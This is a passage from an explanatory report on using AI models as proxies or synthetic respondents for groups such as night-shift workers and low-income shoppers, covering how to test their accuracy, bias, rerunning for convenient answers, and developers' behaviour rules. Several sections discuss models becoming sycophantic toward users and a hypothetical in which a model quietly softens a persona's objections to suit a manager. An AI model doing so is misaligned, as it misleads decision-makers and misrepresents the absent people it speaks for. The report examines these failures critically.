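The proxy's error was more than twice as large as the error from assuming that night workers think like everyone else, so using the proxy is worse than having none. It would also have reported to the board that most night workers favour a plan that most of them oppose.

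Testers can turn the comparison into a score:

skill = 1 − (proxy's error ÷ baseline's error)

The baseline is the simple guess, here the city average. A perfect proxy scores 1, and one that matches the baseline scores 0. This proxy scores 1 − 32/15, or about −1.1. For a set of questions, testers would use the proxy's average error and the baseline's average error.

The authority can find this out by asking a small number of night workers. The proxy's 62% is closer to the truth than the baseline's 45% only if the true figure is above the midpoint, 53.5%. If the authority asks 20 night workers picked at random and six support the plan, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. That range is too wide to plan a service, but all of it is below 53.5%, so 20 conversations are enough to reject the proxy's answer on this question. The authority would need to ask more people if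 the midpoint fell inside the range. If the proxy had said 33%, for example, the midpoint would be 39%, and six supporters out of 20 would not show whether the proxy or the baseline was closer.

Other baselines suit other cases. Testers could use the previous result in the same place for an election, or last year's answers for a yearly staff survey. Where no survey exists, they could assume an even split, which in the bus example would be wrong by 20 points but still more accurate than the proxy.

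*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (December 2026) made this kind of comparison with three models and ten surveys. For disadvantaged groups, the models were less accurate than the survey average. These groups are the hardest to reach and the least likely to have a spokesman, so conveners are most likely to want a proxy for them.

A model might do worse than the average because it learned about a group from people outside it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared what four models wrote in the voice of a group with its members' own writing and with outsiders' imitations. It used six measures for each model, giving 24 comparisons per group. On one set of questions, the models' text was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own writing in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16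 of 24 for non-binary people. The same was true in 23 of 24 for White people, so the problem isn't confined to minorities, though on another set of questions the result for White people held in only 15 of 48.

The study's explanation is that online text seldom reveals who wrote it, and text that mentions an identity often comes from someone who doesn't share it. The models it tested are old, but newer ones still learn from such text. Much of the public writing about night-shift workers probably comes from journalists and health researchers who work during the day. A proxy that learned their view would treat night workers as more unusual than they are, and its estimates would move away from the city average, perhaps in the wrong direction.

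### Errors that cancel out

Suppose half of the night workers are nurses and half are cleaners. In reality, 40% of the nurses and 60% of the cleaners want an earlier first bus, but the proxy estimates 60% of the nurses and 40% of the cleaners. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, even though its figure for each group is off by 20 points.

Real tests show a milder version of this. In Verasight's study of digital twins, the average error was 6.6 points for the whole sample but 10.4 to 13.8 points for the party groups within it. Morris and Leff recall earlier work in which errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30. Some of the difference arises because chance affects smaller samples more. But in a subgroup of 500 people, chance alone would produce an average error of less than 2 points, far too little to explain errors of this size.

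The most prominent recent test comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-profit that runs some of the best-known opinion polls in the United States. Pew built digital twins from profile information about respondents and compared the twins' answers with the results of high-quality polls. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concludes that such synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly. They were especially prone to error for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew has a stake in the result because it holds that speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion, although it doesn't sell surveys to clients as Verasight does.

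The errors for Republicans and Black adults matter for different reasons. Republicans are a large group with many elected representatives, so they can publicly correct a synthetic poll that misstates their views. Black adults are a smaller share of the population, so a synthetic poll could badly misstate their views and still come close to the right national figure, and a convener who looked only at that figure would not notice the error.

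A chapter of the same report (Smith 2026, in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*) found that the synthetic respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal. A planner who used such a proxy might tell the board that nurses and cleaners want opposite things, or that nearly every night worker hates the new timetable, when opinion within each group is mixed.

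Other tests have found the reverse. When Verasight simulated voters in the 2026 Senate elections, its synthetic respondents generally got the direction of demographic divides right but made them too small. The way in which a developer extracts answers from the model may explain part of the conflict. Suppose 55% of nurses and 45% of cleaners support a proposal, and the model knows this:

| How the proxy produces its figures | Nurses | Cleaners | Gap |
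|---|---|---|---|
| Real opinion | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Each persona gives the likeliest answer for its occupation | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| The model estimates a percentage for each group and stays close to the average | 52% | 48% | 4 points |

When each persona gives its most likely answer, a small majority becomes unanimous, which exaggerates the gap. Verasight instead had its model estimate the probability that each persona would vote a certain way. A model that avoids extreme estimates shrinks the gap. The two tests also used different questions and models, so the difference in method can't be the whole explanation. Still, a convener should ask a supplier how its program calculates percentages, and should expect a different kind of error from each method.

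Testers can easily miss that a proxy understates the differences between groups, because correlation, a common measure of agreement, can be high even when the estimated differences are too small. Suppose four groups differ from the average by −20, −10, +10 and +20 points, and a proxy estimates −10, −5, +5 and +10. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though every estimated difference is half as large as it should be. In Verasight's Senate test, the correlation for subgroup differences was 0.79. The convener should also compare the sizes of the estimated and actual differences.

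### Answers that are too much alike

A proxy can also get the totals right and misjudge how strongly people feel. Suppose the authority asks night workers about moving the depot stop:

| | Strongly support | Support | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real workers | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| The proxy | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% |

In both rows, half support the move and half oppose it, and the average answer on a four-point scale is the same. A test based on either number would show no error, but the proxy has missed nearly all of the people with strong feelings, the ones who might quit their jobs or go to the newspapers.

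Total variation distance, a simple measure, does detect this. Testers take the difference between the rows for each option, ignore the minus signs, add the results and halve the sum. Here that gives (18 + 18 + 18 + 18)/2, or 36 points, so 36% of the proxy's answers would have to change for its distribution to match the workers'.

Researchers found this narrowness early, and it has persisted. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, tested how accurately ChatGPT could reproduce American public opinion and found that its answers varied far less than those of real respondents. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* lists answer options that people chose and the model almost never did. If the authority used the proxy to draft its survey, it might drop "I would stop working nights" because no persona chose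 it, and the real workers would then be unable to select that answer.

The same check works for reasons. The testers could ask 40 workers why they oppose the cut and run the proxy 40 times. Suppose 12 workers mention taxi fares, nine mention safety and the rest give a dozen different reasons, while the proxy mentions taxi fares in 38 runs. The proxy has then found one real reason and missed the others, though any single answer from it would seem sensible to the board.

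### Repeated runs and different models

Bisbee and colleagues also found that the same prompt gave different results over three months. A convener who tests a proxy in March and uses it in June may in effect be using a different program, even if nobody at the authority has changed it. The supplier should state which version of the model it tested and tell the convener when the version changes.

A proxy's answers can change within a single day if the options are reordered or the wording changes slightly. Testers can ask each question 20 times, shuffling the options and varying the wording, then report the spread as well as the average. If support for the phone-booked bus ranges from 35% to 70% depending on how the planner words the question, the average is not very informative.

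More runs reduce only the random part of the error. A supplier might simulate 10,000 night workers and quote a margin of error of 1 point, using the formula pollsters use for a random sample. That formula assumes that each respondent adds new information about the group. Simulated respondents all draw on the same model, so if the model's estimate of support is 62%, adding personas only measures that estimate more precisely. In the example above, the real error would be 32 points despite the quoted margin of 1.

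Trying a second model can expose a problem. If one model estimates 62% and another 35%, at least one is badly wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because companies train their models on much of the same text and the models may make the same mistake. The authority still needs the workers' answers to find out whether the models are right.

In *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight found that a newer model and more detailed prompts did not reliably improve results, and that results were sensitive to how the researchers configured the system. Developers therefore have many settings to try, and picking the one that tests best can make the error look smaller than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt, all with a true average error of 10 points, and chance moves each test result up or down by about 2 points. The best of the 20 will typically show an error of around 6. The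 developer will report that figure in good faith, but the convener will get results that are off by 10 points on average. To avoid this, the developer should choose a version using one set of questions and measure its error on a separate set.

### Fourteen Senate races

Elections allow an unusually clean test because the result does not exist when the model makes its prediction and is public afterwards. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports such a test on 14 competitive races. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a detailed statistical breakdown of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and national figures for party identification. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 estimated how each persona would vote. The researchers fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with the averages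 of real polls from the same day.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error. The researchers square each miss, average the squares and take the square root, so large misses count for more. This makes it possible to separate the lean that all the forecasts shared from the errors that differed from state to state:

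(root-mean-square error)² = (average lean)² + (remaining error)²

The synthetic respondents' error of 8.3 points combines a shared lean towards Republicans of 5.7 points with other error of 6.0 points (8.3² ≈ 5.7² + 6.0²). The polls' error of 6.4 points combines a lean of 3.8 points with other error of 5.1 points (6.4² ≈ 3.8² + 5.1²). Without the lean, the difference between the two methods would shrink from 1.9 points to about 0.9, so most of the synthetic method's disadvantage came from leaning further towards Republicans than the polls did. Nobody could have subtracted the lean in advance, because its size was unknown until the votes were in.

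The human polls did better, but not by much, and 14 races in one year are too few to show that they always will. The two methods differed by only one race in the number of winners they called. Someone who sells synthetic polls could fairly say that a program came within 2 points of an established industry at a fraction of the cost. They could add that Verasight built the system it tested, and that a company with more to gain from success might have built a better one.

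However, Verasight describes elections as "arguably a best-case scenario" for the method, and this seems right. Americans' votes follow party lines closely, and the personas started from a population that already matched the last election. Those adjustments also relied on real votes and surveys, so the result does not show what a model can do without asking people. The largest errors were among young voters, independents who lean to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024, whose choices were harder to predict from party. Party does not predict what night workers think about buses either, and a developer would have no earlier vote on the subject to adjust to.

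### Where simulated answers have come close

Some of the best results come from product research. In a 2025 study, the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs compared simulated consumers with 57 product surveys totaling about 9,300 respondents. According to the literature notes *synthetic respondents*, the simulated consumers reached 90% of human test-retest reliability when they ranked personal care products. Test-retest reliability is how closely repeated surveys of real people agree, which is the best anyone could expect from a simulation. If two surveys of real people produced rankings with a correlation of 0.8, the simulated ranking would have a correlation of about 0.72 with the human one.

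A company with 30 ideas for a toothpaste can use a ranking like that to discard the worst 20 before it pays for a survey. But according to the same notes, the simulated answers fell in too narrow a range for absolute measurement, so the company could not use them to predict what share of shoppers would buy. The notes also list a study by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which models approximated the overall ranking, but their answers were too positive about the products and varied less than those of real consumers. This suggests that a proxy might help the transport authority choose which four of 12 timetables to show the workers, but it could not replace the vote on those four.

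AI systems have also been good at predicting how people respond to persuasion. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* in which Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American social science experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave GPT-4, now a very old model, descriptions of hypothetical respondents and the messages that the real participants had read, and asked it to estimate their answers. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results, though accuracy differed between groups.

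An experiment measures how much a message changes opinion, not the overall level of opinion. A model may correctly predict that a story about a stranded nurse will win more support for night buses than a table of figures, but be wrong about how many people support them or how much the story helps. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites evidence that language models tend to overestimate the effects found in experiments. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect, but a campaign that relied on the model would gain only a third of the support it expected. Bickley warns that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding their behaviour, and that simulated respondents are not a direct substitute for real ones.

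### Twins that match and twins that don't

Results for digital twins seem to conflict even more sharply. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* cites a relative accuracy of 85% for twins built from interviews. But Peng and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *synthetic respondents*, found an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and their twins' answers across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study that also concluded that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals behind them.

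Part of the conflict arises because the numbers measure different things. Relative accuracy is the rate at which the twin matches a person's answers, divided by the rate at which the person matches their own earlier answers. If people repeat their earlier answers 80% of the time, a relative accuracy of 85% means the twin gives the person's answer 68% of the time.

A program can achieve high relative accuracy without using any information about individuals. Suppose 80% of night workers give the same answer to each of a series of yes-or-no questions, and workers repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A program that always gives the most common answer matches the average worker 80% of the time, which is a relative accuracy of 89%. But it gives every worker the same answers, so it can't distinguish a nurse who wants the bus from one who doesn't, which is the ability that correlation across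 people measures.

The interview-based twins may have done more than give common answers, but an accuracy figure for twins needs its own baseline, which is how often the most common answer would have matched. In an August 2025 study, Verasight set out to measure four things separately: population percentages, subgroup attitudes, whether each simulated person gave the same answer as the real one, and questions outside the model's training data. A product can do well on one and badly on another. A convener predicting a group's vote needs accurate percentages, while someone sending a twin to speak for one tenant needs it to give the answers that tenant would give.

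The twins also drew on different data. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) observe in *Synthetic Personalities* that most published twins are either coarse personas, with a few demographic facts, or detailed ones built from surveys and interviews that researchers collected for the purpose. Neither matches the usual commercial situation, where a firm wants to build twins from data it already has, such as loyalty-card records and old questionnaires. If a supplier cites results from twins based on long interviews but builds its own from an age, a job and a postcode, those results don't show how accurate its product is.

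A proxy's accuracy also depends on what its source material covers. A long interview about a nurse's life may reveal enough to predict her views on taxes and her trust in government, but nothing about whether she would wait 20 minutes at an unlit bus stop. The test questions should therefore resemble the ones the convener will later ask.

Optimism about the method dates to 2023, when Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys and asked how each had voted. According to Verasight, its answers matched the participants' reported votes about 90% of the time, and *AI-generated survey data* gives correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 over three elections. This kind of match between a model and a human population became known as "algorithmic fidelity". But the elections were already over and much discussed online, and party loyalty alone predicts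 most American votes. In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues found that such techniques worked much better for majority groups, especially White Americans, than for others.

### Combining a proxy with a few interviews

Even if the authority has to interview night workers to test the proxy, the proxy can still be useful, because the interviews can correct its estimates. Suppose the authority has basic job details for all 9,000 night workers, and the proxy uses them to predict each worker's answer. Overall, it predicts 62% support for the phone-booked bus. The authority then asks 100 workers picked at random. The proxy had predicted 60% support among those 100, but only 30% support the plan. Because the proxy was 30 points too high in this sample, the authority subtracts 30 points from 62% and estimates that 32% of all night workers support the plan.

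The correction removes a consistent error, however large. How much the proxy then contributes depends on whether it can tell workers apart. If *r* is the correlation between its predictions and people's real answers, and statisticians give the predictions the best possible weight, 100 interviews become as informative as 100/(1 − *r*²) interviews without the proxy:

| Correlation between predictions and real answers | 100 interviews are worth |
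|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 278 |

At the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found, using the twins would save the authority four interviews in every hundred, which someone could do in another hour at the canteen. At a correlation of 0.8 the saving would be large, but a proxy would mostly reach that level on questions that resemble old ones.

A proxy might also be useful for questions that nobody has time to ask. The test supports this only for questions similar to those the workers answered, and only while their circumstances stay the same. Accurate predictions of their views on bus times in March don't show that the proxy can predict their views on night pay. The proxy would also need a new test if the hospitals changed their shifts or the supplier changed the model.

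The authority and the union should agree on a pass mark before they see any results. They might require the proxy to beat the city average in every main occupation, with an average error of no more than 10 points in each, on questions the union helped to write. If the proxy passes for nurses but fails for cleaners, the authority can use its estimates for nurses but has to ask the cleaners themselves.

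## When the user and the represented group want different things

A proxy that passes its test can still mislead people if the user wants a particular answer and keeps asking until the proxy gives it. The temptation to do this depends on what the user stands to gain. A tenant who sends her own agent to a residents' meeting wants it to get her views right. A tenants' association that questions a proxy for its members mostly wants the same, though its officers may hope the proxy supports a rent strike they have already planned. A landlord who asks a simulated tenant about a rent rise is better off, at least for now, if the tenant sounds content.

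Whether an organisation's interests conflict with those of the group it consults can depend on the question. The transport authority and the night workers both want bus shelters in the right places, so the authority has little reason to misread the workers on that subject. But when it plans to cut the service, it benefits from hearing that they can manage. A convener should therefore check for a conflict of interest when it buys the product and each time it asks a proxy a new kind of question.

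### A proxy that works for the person it represents

AI Frontiers published a proposal for personal political proxies in which the user and the represented person are the same, so the most likely conflict is with the company that built the proxy. According to the proposal, proxies won't work if they lean towards that company's views.

Suppose a state votes on a tax on data centres, and the developer of a popular agent owns several. The company could influence the result without falsifying anyone's vote by having its agent describe the measure as "a tax on internet services" to users who have no settled opinion. If a million people use the agent, 200,000 of them are undecided, and the description turns 5% of those from yes to no, the margin changes by 20,000 votes.

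A developer has to build in some limits of its own, such as refusing to forge a signature. These are acceptable if users can see them and they apply whatever a user's politics, but a preference about the tax is different. OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* not to compromise its models' objectivity through system messages (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) and to optimise for users' benefit, not revenue. But a firm that builds a voting app on such a model adds its own instructions, so its users would need the same promise from that firm. As a simple extra safeguard, the agent could hand its user every decision that affects the developer's business.

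Another question is how often the agent should check with its user. AI Frontiers suggests that it need not ask when the user's past behaviour clearly indicates an answer. Otherwise it could show the user its guess and learn from the correction, as often as the user likes. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, seems stricter. Under the October 2026 version, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model may help users reflect but must not treat its prediction of their choice "as a decision the user has already made". The two are compatible if a voter tells her agent to handle all parking questions by itself, because she has decided to delegate them. They conflict if the agent votes on a new subject because she would probably agree.

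An agent can also agree with its user too readily. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a 2025 study, had people use a chatbot and then answer 62 questions, mainly about its replies on politics and personal advice. Thirty-eight participants passed the attention checks. The study found that models often become more sycophantic when they have context from a user's past interactions, which is awkward for personal proxies because they depend on knowing their users well. If a user curses cyclists after a bad commute, her agent might record opposition to bike lanes as a lasting view and later present it to her as her own. AI Frontiers warns that people who come to believe an AI's version of their preferences could lose their own convictions and drift towards extremes.

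### Getting the answer you want

The conflict is sharper when the user and the group are on opposite sides of a transaction. Suppose a supermarket chain plans to charge £2 for each online order under £40, and its pricing manager asks an AI proxy for low-income customers whether they would accept the fee. She has already included the income in next year's budget, so she hopes for a yes, and she can get one without lying.

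The user might begin by describing the customer as "a busy parent who values convenience". A colleague might describe the same woman as a parent who spends £45 a week on food, in two orders of about £22, because she rarely has £40 in her account. The fee would cost her £4 a week, or 9% of her food budget. Both descriptions are true, but the first leaves out the financial details that would give the model a reason to object to the fee.

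Material that the user shows a persona can also have a large effect. During the 2024 general election in Britain, the polling company Ipsos had AI personas read local candidates' statements. According to Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, four of the five personas then preferred a candidate from a party they had not preferred before, whereas news summaries of the debates had little effect. Five is a very small sample, and Ipsos recommended such personas mainly for creative work. Still, real voters rarely change parties at anything near that rate after reading a leaflet. If the pricing manager shows her persona a page on the benefits of the fee, she should suspect that customers would be harder to persuade.

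A question can also be leading. "Would you make a small contribution to keep home delivery in your area?" invites a different answer from "Would you pay £2 more for the same groceries?" People tend to endorse whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Models may not share this tendency, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) finds fault with an earlier test of whether they do. The earlier researchers had turned existing questions into yes-or-no questions by adding "don't you agree", and a "yes" to such a question can mean either agreement or disagreement.

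The retailer can avoid the problem by asking half of its simulated customers whether the fee is fair and the other half whether it is unfair. If 60% of the first group call it fair and 60% of the second call it unfair, the wording accounts for much of the result.

Models may also conform to the opinions of whoever is asking, which is the form of sycophancy researchers study most. It is hard to measure because, as *BASIL* (2025) points out, a prompt meant to tempt a model into agreement may contain real evidence, in which case a changed answer may be reasonable. For example, a customer might well change her mind if she learned that the fee would keep a local depot open, but a persona (the model speaking as that customer) learns nothing about the fee if the manager says only that head office expects customers to accept it.

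Any user can test for this by asking the question many times, half the time with a note that head office expects customers to accept and half with a note that it expects them to refuse. If 60% accept in one version and 35% in the other, the user's stated opinion has shifted the result by 25 percentage points, and the retailer should not rely on either figure.

### Rerunning until an answer suits

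The easiest way for users to get the answer they want from a persona is to ask again. If the persona accepts a fee in 30% of runs, a manager who asks five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of getting at least one acceptance she can present. Averaging all the runs would prevent this, but she could still try another model or change the settings.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much setup choices matter when language models predict people's answers. Eighty-five people had completed two questionnaires, one measuring the belief that people get what they deserve and the other comparing gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins had language models predict their answers in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the personal details it received, and whether the questions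 came together or separately.

Among the real people, the correlation between the two scores was 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One user could therefore have reported that people who believe in a just world strongly tend to favour one group, while another user could have reported that they tend to favour the other group. The most accurate set-up gave 0.24, but raising its randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the whole spread, because the range was just as wide among set-ups with the randomness setting at zero.

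The human correlation was uncertain too. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations were typically off by 0.26, so an average simulation did about as well as a survey of some 42 people. The simulations are more dangerous because a user can choose among them. Running 252 simulations costs far less than repeating a human survey 252 times, and in 99.7% of the splits at least one of the set-ups beat the human half.

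Cummins also reran part of a well-known study by Argyle and colleagues with 66 alternative set-ups. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so two suppliers could honestly quote very different figures for the same method.

Neither experiment involved users who wanted a particular answer, so the results show how much freedom such a user would have to get one, but not how often users do this. An audience would have trouble noticing, because a run the user picked for its convenient answer reads as naturally as any other. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in a magazine for campaign professionals, argues that plausible answers are therefore more dangerous than ridiculous ones, which nobody would act on.

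### Political parties and their simulated voters

Political parties had this problem before language models existed. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Britain's Labour Party, where people used focus-group findings selectively, or leaked them, to help their own faction. A human focus group takes weeks to organise, which limits how many a faction can commission. Simulations remove that limit, and Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which someone keeps ordering simulations until one produces the result they want.

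Their paper sets out when a party may use simulated groups at all. It begins with the purpose. If strategists want to learn how voters make sense of an issue, and how opinions form as people talk, they need a human group in every case. Simulated participants tend to be agreeable, slip out of character and drop minority views, so they can create a consensus that real voters would not reach. If strategists only want to compare messages, a simulation may help, and the requirements rise with the damage an error could do:

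| If the simulation is wrong | What the party needs for comparing messages |
|---|---|
| Only an internal brainstorm suffers | Personas written from scratch, or built on some voter data |
| The party makes a limited and reversible mistake | Personas built on voter data, with corrections from real people |
| The mistake spreads through paid advertising or targeting | Simulations corrected by real people, and live tests before anything goes out |

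In an invented example, a political party simulates swing voters' reactions to three messages. A does best, B comes second and C attracts little interest. The party drops C and shows the other two to real swing voters, who respond more strongly to B and doubt A for reasons that did not come up in the simulation. The simulation saved the cost of testing C, but relying on it alone would have led the party to choose A over B. If the simulation had underrated C, the error would have been harder to find, because the party would not have shown C to real voters.

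In an interview with Karpas, Novelli said that parties should not base decisions such as whether to join an alliance on simulated voters.

The paper's list of procedural safeguards is its most useful part for dealing with conflicts of interest. A party should document how it designed each simulation, and the team that commissions a simulation should not be the team that interprets it. Someone inside the party should have the power to demand a different simulation or a human group, and outsiders should audit the riskiest uses. Novelli and colleagues would also forbid parties from simulating another party's voters to design attacks, and from using simulations to find messages that discourage people from voting or to refine disinformation, however accurate the simulations are.

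These safeguards would carry over well to the supermarket, but the table less so, because it grades the risk of an error regardless of who would suffer from it. For the retailer, a £2 fee is a limited and reversible mistake, but dropping it six months later wouldn't undo the harm to a customer who had gone without food to pay it.

Simulated opinion can also influence the group it is supposed to describe. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, told Karpas she worries about leaders who get their idea of the public from AI and then reflect it back to the public. The supermarket might announce that most of its lower-income customers accept the fee. An angry customer would then think she was unusual and might not complain.

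### What the developers' rules say about absent people

If the supermarket's proxy runs on a commercial model, the developer's rules apply to it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It distinguishes between principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, and people who give no instructions but whose interests still count, "such as third parties in the conversation". The supermarket is a principal, while its customers are at most third parties and aren't in the conversation.

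Claude should show good judgement about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals. Anthropic's example is a negotiation in which Claude is honest and considerate towards the other side "without representing their interests". That works when the other side can speak for itself. The supermarket's case is different because it has instructed the model to represent the people on the other side. Following that instruction would mean stating the customers' objections fully, but what the manager hopes to achieve gives the model a reason to soften them. The negotiation example doesn't settle whether the instruction or the manager's goal should prevail.

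Businesses that build on Claude may give it a persona and restrict its topics, as long as there is plausibly a legitimate reason. For example, an airline may tell it not to discuss the weather so that customers don't take its remarks as a forecast of delays. An instruction that a simulated customer never discuss her household budget could also pass this test because it would make sense in a study of website design, but in a study of fees it would exclude the main objection.

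The constitution limits what businesses can direct. For example, when a business's aims conflict with its users', Claude should not follow the business if that means causing significant harm to third parties. It is unclear whether this protects the customers. Two fees a week come to £208 a year, which is serious for a family that spends £45 a week on food, but the harm would come from the retailer's later decision rather than directly from what the model wrote.

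Honesty offers firmer protection. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it interacts with, and should sincerely assert only what it believes. A line spoken in character is arguably not a sincere assertion, but if the manager stops the role-play and asks whether most low-income customers would really accept the fee, the rule applies in full. Users should routinely ask that question, and ask what the persona left out. The board members who later see the slide get less protection because they never interact with the model.

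OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the two values most relevant to absent people. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Those affected would include a customer who can't afford a £40 order.

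An absent member of the represented group still has no way to instruct the model. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what developers allow. Mowshowitz finds this chain of command essentially unchanged. He notes that users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling an action's side effects because it has a lower rank, though he reports that an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, found no practical difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in hard cases.

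The supermarket is a hard case. Suppose the persona objects to the fee, the manager rewrites it, the new persona objects too, and she asks for a third version that is "more realistic". Both companies want their models to take account of people like the customer and to follow reasonable instructions from people like the manager. Askell and Carlsmith offer a helpful principle, that a model which declines part of a task should do so openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector". The model could write the third persona and note that the first two had objected, or refuse and say so, but it should not quietly write a weaker one. Askell and Carlsmith also admit that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the document intends, so a convener can't treat either company's rules as a guarantee.

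### Loyal to the user, the group or the facts

One view is that a proxy should do what its user wants, because the user pays for it, knows what it is for and can take responsibility for the result. This is right for rehearsals. A campaign practising for a hostile interview needs a persona as hostile as the campaign requests, even if few real voters are that hostile.

Giving users the answer they want is wrong when that answer will be used as evidence, and it often doesn't help the users either. If a proxy for a supermarket's customers gives the pricing manager a welcome but false answer and the customers leave, the supermarket loses their business. So the company has a commercial reason to want an accurate prediction of whether customers will stay, even if the manager doesn't. It has much less reason to care whether those who stay cut back on food.

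Others would make the proxy loyal to the group. The customers have nobody to match the supermarket's pricing department, so a proxy that argued their side would make the discussion fairer. It would also nearly fulfil the duty Salkin gives representatives, to use their platform for the group's benefit. But someone has to tell the proxy what would benefit the customers, and when Fulay and colleagues told models to serve people's interests, the models drifted towards their own opinions. An advocate that objects to every fee, to 50p as firmly as to £5, also gives the board no information about this one, and the board will soon ignore it.

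The remaining option, accurate reporting regardless of whom it favours, seems the fairest, but it can harm the people being represented. Suppose most low-income customers would keep ordering even at £3, because the nearest other supermarket is two bus rides away. A real customer would have the sense to keep this to herself, but a faithful proxy would reveal it to the retailer, which could then charge £3.

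Market researchers have always tried to find out what people will pay, but the people they survey agree to answer and can refuse a question or bluff. When a retailer questions simulated customers instead, the people being imitated don't know about it, and the simulation has no interests to protect by withholding an answer.

### Other people's paid representatives

People often depend on someone paid by a third party, and several professions have rules for this. Insurance companies, for example, commonly pay the lawyers who defend their policyholders. In the United States, professional rules generally permit such arrangements if the client agrees, the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgement, and the lawyer keeps the client's secrets. The supermarket's proxy meets none of these conditions, because the customers have not agreed, the retailer writes the instructions, and the retailer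 receives whatever the proxy reveals. Calling it the customers' advocate would be misleading even if it argued well.

A court-appointed guardian can be loyal to someone who hasn't consented to the arrangement. The guardian makes decisions for a person who can't, such as a man with advanced dementia, and may be paid from his savings or from public funds. The guardian stays loyal because a court can examine the accounts and appoint someone else. No court oversees the retailer's proxy. Low-income customers can also say what they think about a delivery fee, so the usual reason for having a guardian doesn't apply.

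An interpreter comes closest to the ideal of accurate reporting. Even an interpreter paid by the hospital has to pass on a patient's complaint that the doctor isn't listening, without softening it. But the interpreter is translating something the patient said, and the patient or a bilingual relative may notice a mistake. A proxy has no original statement to translate, so the only way to check whether it reports accurately is to compare its output with real answers from the group.

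In these professions, who pays matters less than who can give orders and who can detect disloyalty. This suggests that any proxy whose answers will influence a decision should report accurately by default, and that someone other than the user should control the persona and the questions. A person or organisation that the group can dismiss should do the advocacy. Accurate reports can expose a group's bargaining position, so a convener negotiating with the group should not ask a proxy how much the group's members would put up with.

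### A fairer way to ask about the fee

The supermarket could ask a debt-advice charity to write the personas and the questions, and fix the number of runs in advance. The charity would probably begin by replacing the word "accept", which could mean several things. The results might look like this:

| Question | Simulated customers who say yes |
|---|---|
| Would you keep ordering? | 70% |
| Could you pay the fee without cutting back on food? | 35% |
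| Is the fee fair? | 15% |

The manager could have gotten any of these figures from her original question, and she could have told the board that 70% of low-income customers accept the fee. With all three figures, the board would see that many customers would pay because they had no choice.

The figures would still be simulated, and the supermarket has little excuse for not asking real customers, since it has an email address for everyone who places small orders. If 200 customers picked at random answered the same three questions, the results would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points, apart from any bias due to who replies. The simulation would have helped to improve the questions, which is a reasonable use for it. Some customers might also propose something nobody had thought to ask about, such as getting over the £40 limit by placing one £44 order and paying for it in two instalments.

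## Using the proxy in a meeting, a design review or a policy draft

The supermarket's simulated customers improved its questions without appearing before the board. Many conveners want the proxy in the room so that the people about to make a decision will hear it. They then have to choose when it speaks, whether it speaks as a person, what to tell the audience about it, whether it may vote or make concessions, and what to record in the minutes.

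### An empty chair at a citizens' assembly

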